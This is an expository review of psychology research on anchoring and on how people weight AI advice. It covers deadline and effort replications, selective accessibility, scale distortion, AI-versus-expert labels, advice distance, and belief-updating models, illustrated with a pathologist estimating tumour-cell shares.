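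A remedy that reduces the pull can also make answers less accurate. If the standard deviation of errors is 10 points for the pathologist and 5 for the AI, the ideal weight for her to give the AI's estimate is 0.8, which leaves her final errors with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Reducing that weight to 0.5 would raise the standard deviation to 5.6. Any test of a remedy therefore needs to measure accuracy as well as the pull.

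The table gives the predictions for advice seen first. A dagger (†) marks those that need an added assumption, and the rest follow from the accounts as described here.

| | Insufficient adjustment | Selective accessibility | Attribute substitution | Rational weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the pull** | Larger when the plausible range is wider | Larger when the evidence is mixed | Depends on how many people copy† | Own error variance divided by the sum of both variances |
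| **Direction** | Towards the advice | Towards it, or away if the evidence seems not to apply† | Towards the advice | Towards it, or away if the AI has a large known bias† |
| **Effect of distance** | Full acceptance inside the range and a falling pull outside it, if people stop at the first plausible value† | Pull eventually falls, because the evidence limits the answer | Constant pull if the same share of people copy† | Constant pull, or a falling one if the AI sometimes fails badly† |
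| **Spread of answers** | At the edges of people's ranges, or on the advice if it is believable | One shifted group if people have similar evidence† | Two separate groups if nobody partly corrects the copied answer† | One group, closer together than the unaided answers |
| **Time pressure** | Larger pull if all steps go one way† | No clear prediction | More copying if people check less† | Larger pull if only the person's errors grow† |
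| **Source credibility** | No effect, unless trust changes the plausible range† | No effect if people consider the number | The source must seem relevant, but its exact accuracy may not matter† | Pull rises with the accuracy people believe the source has |
| **Best remedy** | More time and effort, if people know which way to adjust† | Looking for evidence in both directions | Making an estimate before seeing the advice† | Accurate information about the AI's errors |

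## Laboratory experiments with arbitrary numbers

Neither rational weighting nor attribute substitution predicts that an arbitrary number will pull people's estimates towards it, so experiments without AI mainly test insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility. If people adjust in steps, a deadline should leave their answers closer to the anchor, and if the anchor works through memory, it should change which facts come to mind. Recent attempts to confirm these predictions have mostly failed, even though the standard experiments keep producing anchoring.

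### Interrupting the adjustment

Röseler and colleagues tested the effect of deadlines in four studies with 898 participants. They preregistered all four, putting their hypotheses and analysis plans on record in advance. Earlier evidence on deadlines was mixed, and none of the studies they reviewed was preregistered.

| Study | People | Task | Time allowed | Pull towards the anchor? | Stronger with less time? |
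|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | Estimating the lengths of rivers | 2 minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Yes | No |
| 2 | 290 | Marking distances between cities on a line | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per distance | No, answers moved away | No |
| 3 | 60 | Choosing between two counts of letters | 1 second per choice, or no limit | No | No |
| 4 | 368 | Answering general knowledge questions | 7 seconds per question, or no limit | Yes | No |

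The river study was a favorable test for insufficient adjustment because people always knew which way to adjust. Each river came with a hint that it was longer or shorter than an anchor, which was half or twice its true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 km more for rivers with high anchors than for rivers of about the same average length with low anchors. The gap was 1,629 km under the time limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations.

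But the time limit may not have made anyone hurry. Röseler and colleagues had planned to check this by averaging three ratings, unless the ratings didn't agree well enough, in which case they would use only the statement "I hurried up". The ratings did not agree enough, and the two groups scored almost the same on that statement. People under the limit did report feeling much more time pressure.

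The timings also give reason for doubt, because the limit may mostly have stopped people from reaching the later rivers, and Röseler and colleagues analysed only the first six. The median time for the task fell from 266 seconds to 124, but most people under the limit finished only 12 to 17 of the 30 rivers. They spent about 7 to 10 seconds on each river, compared with about 9 for people without a limit.

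In the second study, people estimated distances by clicking on a line running from 0 to 1,300 km, with an anchor marked 40% above or below the true distance. Röseler and colleagues scored each answer so that 0 meant repeating the anchor and 1 meant giving the true distance. The average score was 1.29, so on average people moved past the true distance. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km.

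Röseler and colleagues note that other researchers have also seen answers move away from a nearby number marked on a visual scale. The hints may have contributed too. For two cities 411 km apart, the low anchor was about 247 km and the high one about 575 km. A person told the distance was more than 247 km could still click anywhere up to 1,300 km, while a person told it was less than 575 km had only the lower part of the line to choose from. If people guessed somewhere in the remaining range, the low anchor would produce higher answers. With 22 seconds to think, people answered 650 km on average after the low anchor and 444 km after the high one.

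People adjusted about as far with 4 seconds as with 22. However, they could click only in the last two seconds of each trial, so everyone had to answer in a hurry, and the conditions differed in how long people could think beforehand.

The third study showed people a jumble of the letters "b" and "d" for two seconds and asked how many were "b"s. If there were 40, a person might first see the hint "There are more than 15" and then have to choose between 30 and 40. Anchoring should have made people more likely to choose 30, the wrong answer, because it is closer to 15. The hint had no significant effect, with or without a one-second limit for answering. The results leaned slightly in the predicted direction, but Röseler and colleagues recruited only 60 of the 100 participants they had planned for. Because the study was small and found no clear anchoring, it is weak evidence for or against the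 idea that a deadline strengthens anchoring.

The fourth study is the closest to AI advice, because Röseler and colleagues presented each anchor as another participant's answer. Each anchor stayed on the screen for five seconds, and people then estimated the height of the tallest redwood, the number of United Nations members or the top speed of a house cat. Their answers after high and low anchors differed by about 0.67 standard deviations. This time the deadline clearly sped people up, from an average of 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but it didn't make the anchoring significantly stronger.

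However, people could have begun adjusting during the five seconds before the clock started. Röseler and colleagues also excluded 52 people who missed the deadline at least once, and who may have had the most adjusting left to do. They suggest the result could also arise because people discount a stranger's answer by a fixed amount, however long they have. If so, the study would be a poor test of adjustment but still informative about advice.

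Pooling the four studies gives a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and the strength of anchoring, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086. Even the upper end would be a small effect, about 0.17 standard deviations. But two studies found no anchoring, and the river study may not have hurried people, so much of the evidence comes from the fourth.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the model. The model could be defended if adjustment took only a fraction of a second, too little time for even a short deadline to interrupt it. They find this implausible because people in other experiments could report their individual steps, though some had been told to adjust in steps.

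They would rather keep the idea that people adjust in steps and allow those steps to go back and forth, in which case a deadline might make no difference on average. But the theory then no longer predicts the effect of a deadline until someone works out when people change direction.

### Thinking harder about the answer

Epley and Gilovich's case for adjustment also relied on evidence that people adjust further when they think harder. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated part of that work in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. They found that anchoring did not depend on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), on whether people had a second mental task to do, or on whether the researchers had warned them about the bias.

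Kroworsch and colleagues had already tested warnings in 2021. The replication atlas entry for *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists their attempt as a failure. It quotes their conclusion that there is evidence that warnings do not affect adjustment from self-generated anchors, the kind for which adjustment had seemed the most secure explanation.

The failed replications don't undermine all of the evidence that effort matters. Simmons and colleagues found that a prize for accuracy moved people further from an anchor if they knew which direction to adjust, and the replications didn't test the effect of prizes. Back-and-forth adjustment could also explain the new results, because a distracted person might take fewer steps and still end up about as far from the anchor.

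### What an anchor brings to mind

The most direct support for selective accessibility came from Mussweiler and Strack's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (2000), in which people recognised the names of expensive cars faster after considering a high price. Harris, Blower and colleagues tried to replicate a finding from the same paper in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019). Four of their experiments used an existing test that they had chosen as a signature of selective accessibility, and a fifth used a different method. None of the five showed evidence for selective accessibility.

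Harris and colleagues also came to doubt that the theory gives a firm basis for some of these tests, and they advise against using them. This equally weakens their own results as evidence against selective accessibility and the original finding as evidence for it, because neither failure nor success on a test is good evidence about a theory that never clearly predicted the result.

The psychologist Štěpán Bahník took a simpler approach in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021). He asked people to compare a target with an anchor and then name an example from the target's category. If the anchor brought matching examples to mind, someone who had just considered a high average price for cars should be more likely to name a Mercedes than a small Volkswagen. Bahník found no such bias, though people who named higher-value examples also tended to give higher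 estimates.

This supports the model's claim that people base estimates on what comes to mind, but the anchor did not seem to determine what that was. Even the support for that claim is uncertain, because people who already believe that cars are expensive might name an expensive one for that reason. A single example also reveals little of what someone is thinking, and an anchor could change their other thoughts without changing the first example they name.

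Bahník's earlier experiments with Strack had supported the theory. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only what people would have thought of anyway. They asked roughly 600 people online to estimate the price of an average new small city car. Some first judged whether an average new car of any kind costs more or less than $1,000. If that makes people think of small, cheap cars, it should not change their estimate, because the question about city cars would bring those cars to mind anyway. An anchor of $100,000 should make them think of luxury cars, which they would otherwise have ignored.

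The results fitted this reasoning. The average estimate was $17,157 without an anchor, $21,354 after $100,000 and $17,923 after $1,000. Bahník and Strack trimmed extreme answers before averaging. The low anchor was much closer to people's unaided answers, so the same proportional shift would have changed the average less and might have been too small to see. The high anchor moved the average about 5% of the way to $100,000. A 5% shift towards $1,000 would have lowered the average to about $16,340, but it rose slightly.

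A second experiment, with another 600 or so people, used temperatures in New York City. People first judged whether the average for the whole year was above or below 102 °F or −4 °F, then estimated the average for winter or summer.

| | No anchor | After 102 °F | After −4 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter estimate | 29.5 °F | 35.1 °F | 30.4 °F |
| Summer estimate | 82.7 °F | 81.5 °F | 78.4 °F |

The hot anchor raised estimates for winter but not summer, and the cold anchor lowered them for summer but not winter. Insufficient adjustment can't easily explain this, because people who start from 102 °F and stop too soon should give estimates that are too high for either season.

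The anchor that had no effect was again always the nearer one, and a regression that controlled for distance was less conclusive here than it had been for cars. To keep the distance constant, Bahník and Strack ran a third experiment in which everyone estimated the summer temperature and the only anchor was 102 °F. The anchor had no effect on people who had compared it with the temperature for the whole year. Their estimates averaged 82.4 °F, against 82.2 °F for people without an anchor. The average rose to 85.5 °F for people who had compared the anchor with the summer temperature.

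This is the best recent evidence for selective accessibility, and the samples were far larger than those in the original experiments. But Bahník and Strack measured only the final estimates, so they had to infer what people were thinking about. They also offer another explanation, that thinking about the temperature over a whole year might act as a low anchor for summer and cancel out the high one. This low anchor could work by bringing cooler months to mind. The result would then still be consistent with selective accessibility, but it would no longer show that overlapping information removes the effect.

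An AI estimate matters more to the pathologist if it leads her to evidence she would otherwise have missed. If she always examines the densest regions first, an estimate of 60% that leads her to those regions should change little. An estimate of 20% could change more, by leading her to examine sparse regions she usually skips.

### Watching people search

Eye-tracking lets researchers observe people's search for information instead of inferring it. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, tracked the eye movements of 97 people at Tsinghua University while they answered general knowledge questions and estimated the prices of everyday products and quantities in pictures. Some first compared each answer with an anchor, and others gave their estimates directly. The products came with photographs and customer reviews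 for people to search.

People with an anchor spent 17% less time looking at the relevant areas when judging prices and 21% less when judging quantities. Their eyes also jumped more often and over longer distances. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a faster and more efficient search, in which the anchor supplies a hypothesis and people look for information that confirms it.

Shorter viewing times are at least as consistent with people searching less. Someone who took the anchor as a rough answer and only glanced at the reviews would look at them for less time, and so would someone who adjusted a little from the anchor without reading much. People with an anchor had also answered the comparison question first, and in the quantity task they had already seen the picture for two seconds by then, so they may have needed less time afterwards.

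If people search selectively, they should look more at reviews that praise a product after seeing a high price, and more at complaints after seeing a low one. To show this, Yu and colleagues would have to report what people looked at, but they report total viewing time, which can't distinguish a one-sided search from a short but balanced one. Chapman and Johnson's much smaller apartment experiment was more informative because it compared looking times for good and bad features.

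Yu and colleagues also treat wider pupils and slower blinking as signs of adjustment, since both tend to accompany mental effort. In the price task, people with an anchor blinked slightly less and had marginally wider pupils. Neither sign appeared in the other two tasks, and in the quantity task people with an anchor blinked slightly more, if anything.

A second experiment examined adjustment. Thirty-one people answered ten general knowledge questions with anchors at different distances from the middle of ordinary guesses. When the anchor was more extreme, people's answers were further from it, they took longer to answer and their pupils were wider. They also reported more effort and less confidence.

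The distance between answer and anchor is weak evidence of adjustment by itself. A person who ignored every anchor and always said 40 would be 5 away from an anchor of 45 and 40 away from an anchor of 80, and would seem to have adjusted eight times as much from the second. The longer times and wider pupils are better evidence, because the loop requires more steps from a more distant anchor. But surprise at a strange number, or doubt about their own knowledge, could also slow people down without any stepping. Since people answered the same questions more than once, they may also have had to reconcile a new anchor with an answer they remembered giving.

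### Changing the scale instead of the belief

Both accounts assume that an anchor changes what people think about the thing they are judging, or at least how far they think it through. Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that it may instead change how people use numbers. On this account, called scale distortion, 1,000 pounds seems heavier to someone who has just thought about the weight of a wolf. That person then gives a lower number for the weight of a giraffe, even though their mental picture of the giraffe hasn't changed.

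If this holds for AI advice, an estimate of 90% would make 50% seem like a modest share of tumour cells. The pathologist might then write down 55% for a slide she would otherwise have called 45%, even though the slide looks the same to her as it would have without the advice. If she then had to make a decision about the slide without using a number, the anchor should make no difference.

A distorted scale should affect only judgments made on that scale, and Frederick and Mochon's own results fit this. People gave higher weights for a giraffe, in pounds, after estimating a blue whale's weight in pounds, but not after estimating it in tons. In a later study, they asked people whether a camera cost more or less than either $6 or $900, then asked them to estimate its price. The estimates averaged $164 after $6 and $376 after $900. Other people compared the camera with a pack of batteries (about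 $6) or a washing machine (about $900). Their average estimates, $158 and $189, did not differ significantly.

*Variations on anchoring* (2019) notes that the theories disagree about comparisons that include no number. Selective accessibility predicts that comparing a camera with a washing machine will bring expensive cameras to mind, even if nobody has mentioned a price. Scale distortion predicts no effect without a number. Using a larger sample than Strack and Mussweiler had in 1997, Frederick and Mochon found that an anchor for one dimension of a landmark can affect estimates of another if both are in the same units. Strack and Mussweiler's failure to find this effect had been one of the main arguments for selective accessibility.

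However, later research has not supported the limit to a single scale. Harris and Speekenbrink (2016), in *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring*, repeated the giraffe experiment with 835 people, this time using an elephant. Some participants also had to say whether a giraffe weighs more or less than an elephant.

| Before estimating the giraffe's weight in pounds | No comparison | Comparison with the elephant |
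|---|---|---|
| Estimated the elephant in pounds | 1,488 | 1,593 |
| Estimated the elephant in tons | 1,065 | 1,588 |

People who had not thought about an elephant estimated the giraffe's weight at 1,131 pounds. When people considered the elephant's weight without comparing the two animals, their giraffe estimates were higher only if the elephant's weight was in pounds, as Frederick and Mochon would expect. When they did compare the animals, the estimates were higher with either unit. People might have converted tons into pounds, so a distorted scale could still explain this result. Harris and Speekenbrink therefore tested weight and height, which people cannot easily convert into each other. After estimating a wolf's weight and saying whether a giraffe weighs more, people put the giraffe's height at 16.5 feet on average, compared with 19.8 feet for people who had not considered a wolf. They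 seem to have imagined a smaller giraffe.

A follow-up with random numbers was less convincing. People compared a giraffe's weight with a number of pounds that they had seen a machine generate, then estimated its height. The average estimate was 15.3 feet after a low number, 15.7 after a high number and 17.1 with no number. The first two averages did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show the usual pull toward both low and high numbers.

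Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested the account in another way. If anchors work by distorting the scale, their effect should disappear once people have used the scale for something else. In Prague, 512 people compared the sizes of 13 objects, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with numbers from 1 to 1,000 that they watched a slot machine produce. They estimated the sizes in metres, in the same order, only after finishing all 13 comparisons. Twelve other questions about metres therefore came between each anchor and the estimate for the same object.

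The anchors still affected estimates, which rose by about 234 metres as the anchor went from 1 to 1,000, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no clear effect, and people's previous estimate had at most a small one, although these were the most recent numbers that should have distorted the scale.

Selective accessibility explains this fairly well, since what people recalled about the Eiffel Tower during the comparison could still come to mind easily a few minutes later. But people may also have settled on a rough answer during the comparison and remembered it, or remembered the anchor and adjusted from it. Bahník accepts that scale distortion might still explain smaller effects, such as that of one estimate on the next. An AI system that gives a figure for every slide would produce many sequences of estimates like this.

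Bahník also reports that studies of simple number priming, in which just seeing a number is supposed to affect a later answer about something else, have tended not to replicate. This somewhat weakens Wilson's phone book result, which had suggested that an anchor need not be related to the question. Recently seen numbers don't seem to be enough on their own, and in the experiments where arbitrary anchors reliably work, people usually have to compare them with what they are about to judge.

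### Scoring how susceptible people are

Another way to test the theories is to see who anchors most. If anchoring comes from priming, the most susceptible people should be those who respond strongly to other kinds of priming, whereas if it comes from stopping adjustment too early, they should be those who dislike effortful thinking. Researchers have compared anchoring scores with intelligence, narcissism, the main personality traits and other characteristics, but the results are contradictory.

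The low correlations between people's scores on different questions, about 0.13 on average in the 41 studies that Röseler and colleagues collected, help to explain why. Random error in a score hides its relationship with anything else, roughly according to the formula

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \cdot \sqrt{\text{reliability of score A} \cdot \text{reliability of score B}}.$$

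Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. It rises with the number of questions, because errors partly cancel. The typical study in the collection had six, and for $k$ questions with an average correlation of $r$ the reliability is

$$\frac{k \cdot r}{1 + (k-1) \cdot r} = \frac{6 \cdot 0.126}{1 + 5 \cdot 0.126} \approx 0.46.$$

Suppose the true correlation between anchoring and some trait is 0.3, and a questionnaire measures the trait with a reliability of 0.8. The study would then find a correlation of about 0.18 on average. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation, the usual target, requires about 85 people if the correlation is 0.3 but about 230 if it is 0.18. The median study in the collection had 151. Studies would therefore miss many real relationships, and significant results from smaller samples would often be flukes or exaggerations.

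Asking more questions might not make scores of anchoring susceptibility reliable. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, designed a study to measure susceptibility as well as possible. They gave 78 people 18 questions on subjects such as the weight of polar bears and the price of cars, dropped one because of an error and calculated four different scores. Anchoring appeared on 14 of the remaining 17 questions, even though the researchers had explained the effect and asked people to resist it. The estimated reliability was 0.15 for one score and no better than zero for the other three, and if the true reliability is zero, adding participants would not help.

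Knowledge may be part of the reason. A person who knows a lot about animals and little about prices will look resistant to anchoring on a question about animals and susceptible on a question about prices. Röseler and colleagues also found that the few reliable scores tended to measure something other than susceptibility to anchoring. If every anchor in a study is too high, for example, people who give high numbers for everything will stay close to the anchors and look very susceptible.

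Unreliable scores are much less of a problem for experiments that compare groups. A deadline or a distracting task should shift the average answer even if nobody has a stable tendency to anchor, so poor measurement of individuals can't explain the null results for deadlines and distraction. But the result on need for cognition depends on ranking people by how strongly they anchor, so neither Epley and Gilovich's original finding nor the failure to repeat it is strong evidence about adjustment. For the same reason, a hospital could not use this kind of test to identify the pathologists whom a wrong AI estimate would mislead most.

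## Experiments that vary the source and distance of AI advice

Unlike a number on a wheel, an AI system's estimate comes from a source people have opinions about. Researchers can test whether those opinions affect people's answers by showing the same number with different source labels. The simplest form of selective accessibility predicts the same answer under every label, whereas rational weighting and attribute substitution both allow the answer to depend on how people view the source.

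### The same number from an AI or an expert

Shortly before the 2024 Olympics, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning group matches. Separate versions of the study covered football, handball and field hockey, with 24 matches in each. For each match, people saw either no extra information or a probability labelled as an AI's or an expert's assessment. The researchers had produced all of these probabilities themselves by working out a realistic figure from betting odds and then raising or lowering it somewhat. The high and low versions were about 15 percentage points apart.

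Estimates were 4.75 points higher after the high figures than after the low ones, an anchoring index of about 0.32. The difference was about 5.4 points under the AI label (an index of 0.36) and 4.1 points under the expert label (0.27). The 1.3-point gap between the labels was not significant.

This is weak evidence that labels don't matter. Given the standard error, the AI label could have done anything from reducing the effect by half a point to increasing it by about 3 points. The high figures were also close to what people guessed without help, so most of the shift in estimates came from the low figures. Some people may not have believed the labels. Others may have thought an AI and an expert were about equally good at predicting handball, in which case rational weighting also predicts no difference.

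People's unaided estimates were too high on average, perhaps because they forgot that matches can end in a draw, and they were less accurate than the realistic probabilities. Moving part of the way towards a low figure would usually have brought them closer to the realistic probability, so the pull itself does not show a bias either.

At the end of the study, people said which information had helped them most. The table shows how many points higher their estimates were after high figures than after low ones, calculated from the models Wunderlich and colleagues fitted to each group.

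| Most helpful information | Share of people | AI label | Expert label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 17% | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Expert | 29% | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Neither | 51% | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Only people who preferred the AI responded clearly more to one label than the other. This fits rational weighting and attribute substitution better than priming alone, but people may have called the AI helpful because they noticed they had followed it. People who preferred the expert followed both sources about equally.

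Other experiments have found label effects, though not always in the AI's favour. Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, gave 154 people puzzles such as finding the word that goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" ("cheese"). People changed their answers 31% of the time when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 18% when it was labelled as the consensus of other people.

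Part of that difference seems to come from chance differences between the groups. Judging from the published counts, about 59% of the algorithm group's first answers were right, compared with about 73% of the other group's, so the algorithm group had more mistakes to fix. When a first answer was wrong, the algorithm group changed it about 68% of the time and the other group about 60%. A regression that controlled for first answers still found more switching under the algorithm label, so the label probably mattered, but perhaps half as much as the raw rates suggest. The algorithm group's less accurate first answers also explain why it finished with fewer correct answers, which Bogert and colleagues treat as an effect of the label.

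The label had the opposite effect in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, in which people debated a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that had the same instructions under both labels. Compared with a control group, people's confidence in the theory fell by about 14 points if they thought they were talking to a human and about 8 points if they thought it was an AI. The analysis left out 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, so the remaining group may have been unusually trusting. A debate also gives people arguments to consider, unlike advice that is only a number.

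*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* tested whether labeling advice as AI or human changes how people decide whether to agree with it. It used a model in which evidence for agreeing and evidence for disagreeing each build up at a steady rate, and people give the response that reaches its threshold first. In two experiments, evidence built up at the same rate for AI and human advice. The model treats the threshold separately from the rate, so people could still have required less evidence before agreeing with one of the sources.

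The effect of an AI label seems to depend on the task and on what people think of AI. Simple priming does not obviously explain this. A more complicated version could, if people look less hard for evidence consistent with the advice when they distrust its source.

Label effects can't separate attribute substitution from rational weighting, because both predict that people will follow a source more when they trust it more. Testing whether reliance tracks the source's actual accuracy would help distinguish them. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes earlier work in which people gave an algorithm's forecast only slightly more weight when it was more informative relative to their own. This counts against rational weighting, unless people misjudged how informative the two forecasts were.

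People may also default to a simple average. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, when people saw recommendations from two AI systems at once, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the company's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Someone who didn't know how accurate any of the three was might reasonably weight them equally.

### Advice that people know is useless

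People who know that advice is useless should rationally give it no weight, so any influence it still has needs another explanation. In a German dissertation on the overuse of invalid advice, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010) found that people relied heavily on advisers who seemed competent but could not completely ignore useless advice. In later experiments, people still moved towards useless advice after researchers accounted for how much participants meant to use it. This unintended movement did not depend on how good the advice was.

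If that holds for AI, researchers could estimate how much of its influence is unintended. Suppose pathologists move 0.4 of the way to an AI's estimate, but only 0.1 of the way to the same number when they learn that a random number generator produced it. If the unintended part is the same in both cases, it accounts for a quarter of the AI's influence. The other 0.3 would come from treating the number as information, which might be sensible or reflect too much trust. Hütter and Fiedler's comparison of advice with arbitrary anchors follows similar logic.

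The unintended part of the advice's influence, like the pull of arbitrary numbers, would support insufficient adjustment or selective accessibility over substitution. But people may not fully believe that advice is useless when a researcher has chosen to show it to them, and someone who thinks the number has a small chance of being informative should give it a small weight. Letting people watch a wheel being spun to produce the number addresses this doubt better than labelling the advice useless.

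None of the experiments on AI labels told people that the AI's advice was worthless. The closest evidence comes from the Olympic study, where people who found neither source helpful still had an anchoring index of about 0.18. However, they may not have dismissed the numbers while making their estimates. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed afterwards that they would have given the same answers without the numbers.

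AI advice can also be wrong every time without people knowing it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them with a large language model and then answered again. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer every time in one condition and for the wrong answer every time in another.

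When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that argued for right answers persuaded them 67% of the time and the model that argued for wrong answers 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the first model and 48% for the second, so people showed no sign of noticing which model they had. Their trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

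This is weak evidence of irrational reliance. In an earlier test of the same questions, people working alone were right only 47% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so they had little basis for noticing that the model was wrong. They also had good reason to expect a language model to do better than chance. The experiment does show how much people's reliance depends on having some way to check the advice. A pathologist who rarely learns the true share of tumour cells is in much the same position as the group without feedback.

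Jones and colleagues also compared models with human advisers in an experiment with feedback, where people trusted the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A good track record increased trust in the models more than trust in the humans. But these were real conversations, so the difference may be due to the models giving better arguments. In another of their experiments, conversations with a model were much more persuasive than a bare statement of its recommended answer.

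### How far the advice lies from the first answer

The accounts also differ on how much weight people give advice as it gets further from their own view. If people adjust too little from the AI's number, that weight should fall with distance, but it can rise if they adjust too little from their own. Rational weighting predicts a constant weight unless the AI sometimes fails badly.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?*, tested how the distance between people's estimates and AI advice affects their reliance on it, using credit ratings of companies. Across six studies, each with three sessions, people estimated a rating, saw an AI's advice and could then revise their estimate. When the advice was further from the first estimate, people were more likely to revise, but those who did relied relatively less on the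 AI. The effect depended on how much experience people had with the task.

An earlier version of the work, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals’ Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (2022) by Lee, Woo and colleagues, gives figures for both parts of this finding. In it, 257 business students in South Korea each rated 30 companies on a 20-category scale. After seeing the AI's rating, they could change their own only if they said they would accept the advice. They accepted it in 2,520 of 7,710 cases, about a third. Each extra category of distance between the two ratings raised the chance of acceptance by about 6.6 percentage points and lowered the relative pull among those who accepted by about 0.024.

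The falling pull is easy to misread, because it leaves out the people who made no change. The average pull across everyone is

$$\text{average pull} = \text{share who revise} \cdot \text{average pull among those who revise}.$$

If a quarter of people revise when the AI is two categories away, and those who revise move 0.60 of the distance, the average pull across everyone is 0.15. At six categories, using the figures above, about 51% would revise and move about 0.51 of the distance, for an average pull of 0.26. The average pull therefore rises with distance, even though the people who revise move a smaller share of the distance.

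This is easier to explain if people start from their own rating than if they start from the AI's. When the AI's rating is only one category away, their own still seems plausible and they keep it. Their own may no longer seem plausible when the AI's is six categories away, so they change it until they reach a rating that does. Participants in these experiments saw the advice after giving their first answer, so the results can't show what people would do if they saw the AI's rating first.

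Rounding could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone always wants to move 30% of the way to the AI's answer but has to choose a whole category. If the AI is one category away, she wants to move 0.3 of a category, so she stays where she is. If it is two away, she wants to move 0.6 and rounds up to 1, a pull of 0.5. If it is four away, she wants to move 1.2 and rounds down to 1, a pull of 0.25. At larger distances she revises more often, but her pull when she revises is lower, even though she always wants to give the AI the same weight.

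How much the pull of advice falls with distance is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues found a fall of 0.014 per category among students who had seen the company's previous rating and 0.002 among students who had not. The combined estimate of 0.024 is larger than either. At 0.002 per category, moving the advice ten categories further away would lower its pull by only 0.02.

Distrust of surprising advice could explain why people who revised their ratings followed distant advice less closely. But distrust alone would also make people less willing to revise, and they were more willing to when the advice was distant. Perhaps a large gap makes people doubt both ratings, so they move their own only part of the way toward the AI's.

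The researchers also did not randomly assign the distance between the AI's advice and a student's first rating. The AI was more accurate than the students, so a large distance often meant that the student's first rating was badly wrong. Large distances may have been most common for companies that students found hardest to judge and were most willing to reconsider. To isolate the effect of distance, researchers would need to show people with the same first answer different advice for the same company.

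Over the three sessions, people's first estimates became more similar to the AI's advice. If they had learned to rate companies as the AI does, their first estimates were no longer independent of it, and the weight of advice would not measure that part of its influence. A pathologist who would once have estimated 40% may, after a year of using the same software, estimate 50% before seeing its estimate of 60%. If she then answers 55%, her weight of advice is 0.5, but she has moved three quarters of the way from her earlier 40% to the software's 60%. Her first estimate may also have changed because she became better at the task, since a more accurate pathologist will tend to agree more with accurate software.

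*The Confidence Equation*, the Journal of Management Studies' summary of the six studies, adds that people stayed slightly closer to their own first answers when the adviser was human. They followed the AI more when the previous year's rating was close to its advice. This could be sensible, because two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one if they don't share the same errors. Selective accessibility would also predict this result if both numbers led people to the same evidence about the company.

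### What individual answers add

An average shift partway toward advice could mean that everyone moved partway or that only some people copied the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* comes closer to separating these possibilities in an experiment on pension portfolios. Nearly a fifth of people didn't revise their portfolio after seeing an AI's recommendation. Of those who did, 95% moved in the direction of the advice, and they made about half of the suggested change.

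So the typical person compromised, which counts against a simple split between copying and ignoring. But someone who copied the advice on shares and ignored it on bonds could make half of the suggested change overall, just like someone who moved halfway on both. People also made changes unrelated to the advice, perhaps because seeing it prompted them to reconsider the whole portfolio.

Some people wrongly believed that their original portfolio was better than the one the AI recommended. They changed their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of the change was toward the AI's recommendation. Asking only whether people revised would therefore have missed the effect of this belief.

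Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected enough answers to fit models to individual participants. In each of 160 rounds, 377 people in the United States looked at a photograph of a face and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. Roughly half of the participants were told how the AI was trained and how often it was right.

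People hardly changed their answers when the AI confirmed a confident one. They changed them most when it contradicted a confident answer, and less when their first answer had been near 50%. If people treat each announcement as evidence of fixed strength, Bayes' rule predicts instead that uncertain people will change their answers most. Kovach and colleagues found that a flexible version of Bayes' rule predicted the average answers less well than two other rules.

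One of these, weighted inertial updating, has people find the belief closest to their own that is consistent with the AI's announcement, then move part of the way to it:

$$\text{new belief} = (1-w) \cdot \text{old belief} + w \cdot \text{closest belief consistent with the advice}.$$

Suppose the AI says "More likely Over 21" and is right 80% of the time for both age groups. Suppose also that, in the inertial rule, any belief of at least 50% is consistent with the announcement and $w$ is 0.3.

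| First belief that the person is over 21 | After Bayes' rule | After inertial updating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 73% | 43% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% |

Under Bayes' rule, the person who started at 40% moves furthest. Under inertial updating, the person who started at 5% moves furthest, and the person who started at 90% doesn't move. People's actual answers were closer to inertial updating. On average, they stopped responding to "Over 21" once their own belief was above about 62%, and to "Under 21" once it was below about 31%.

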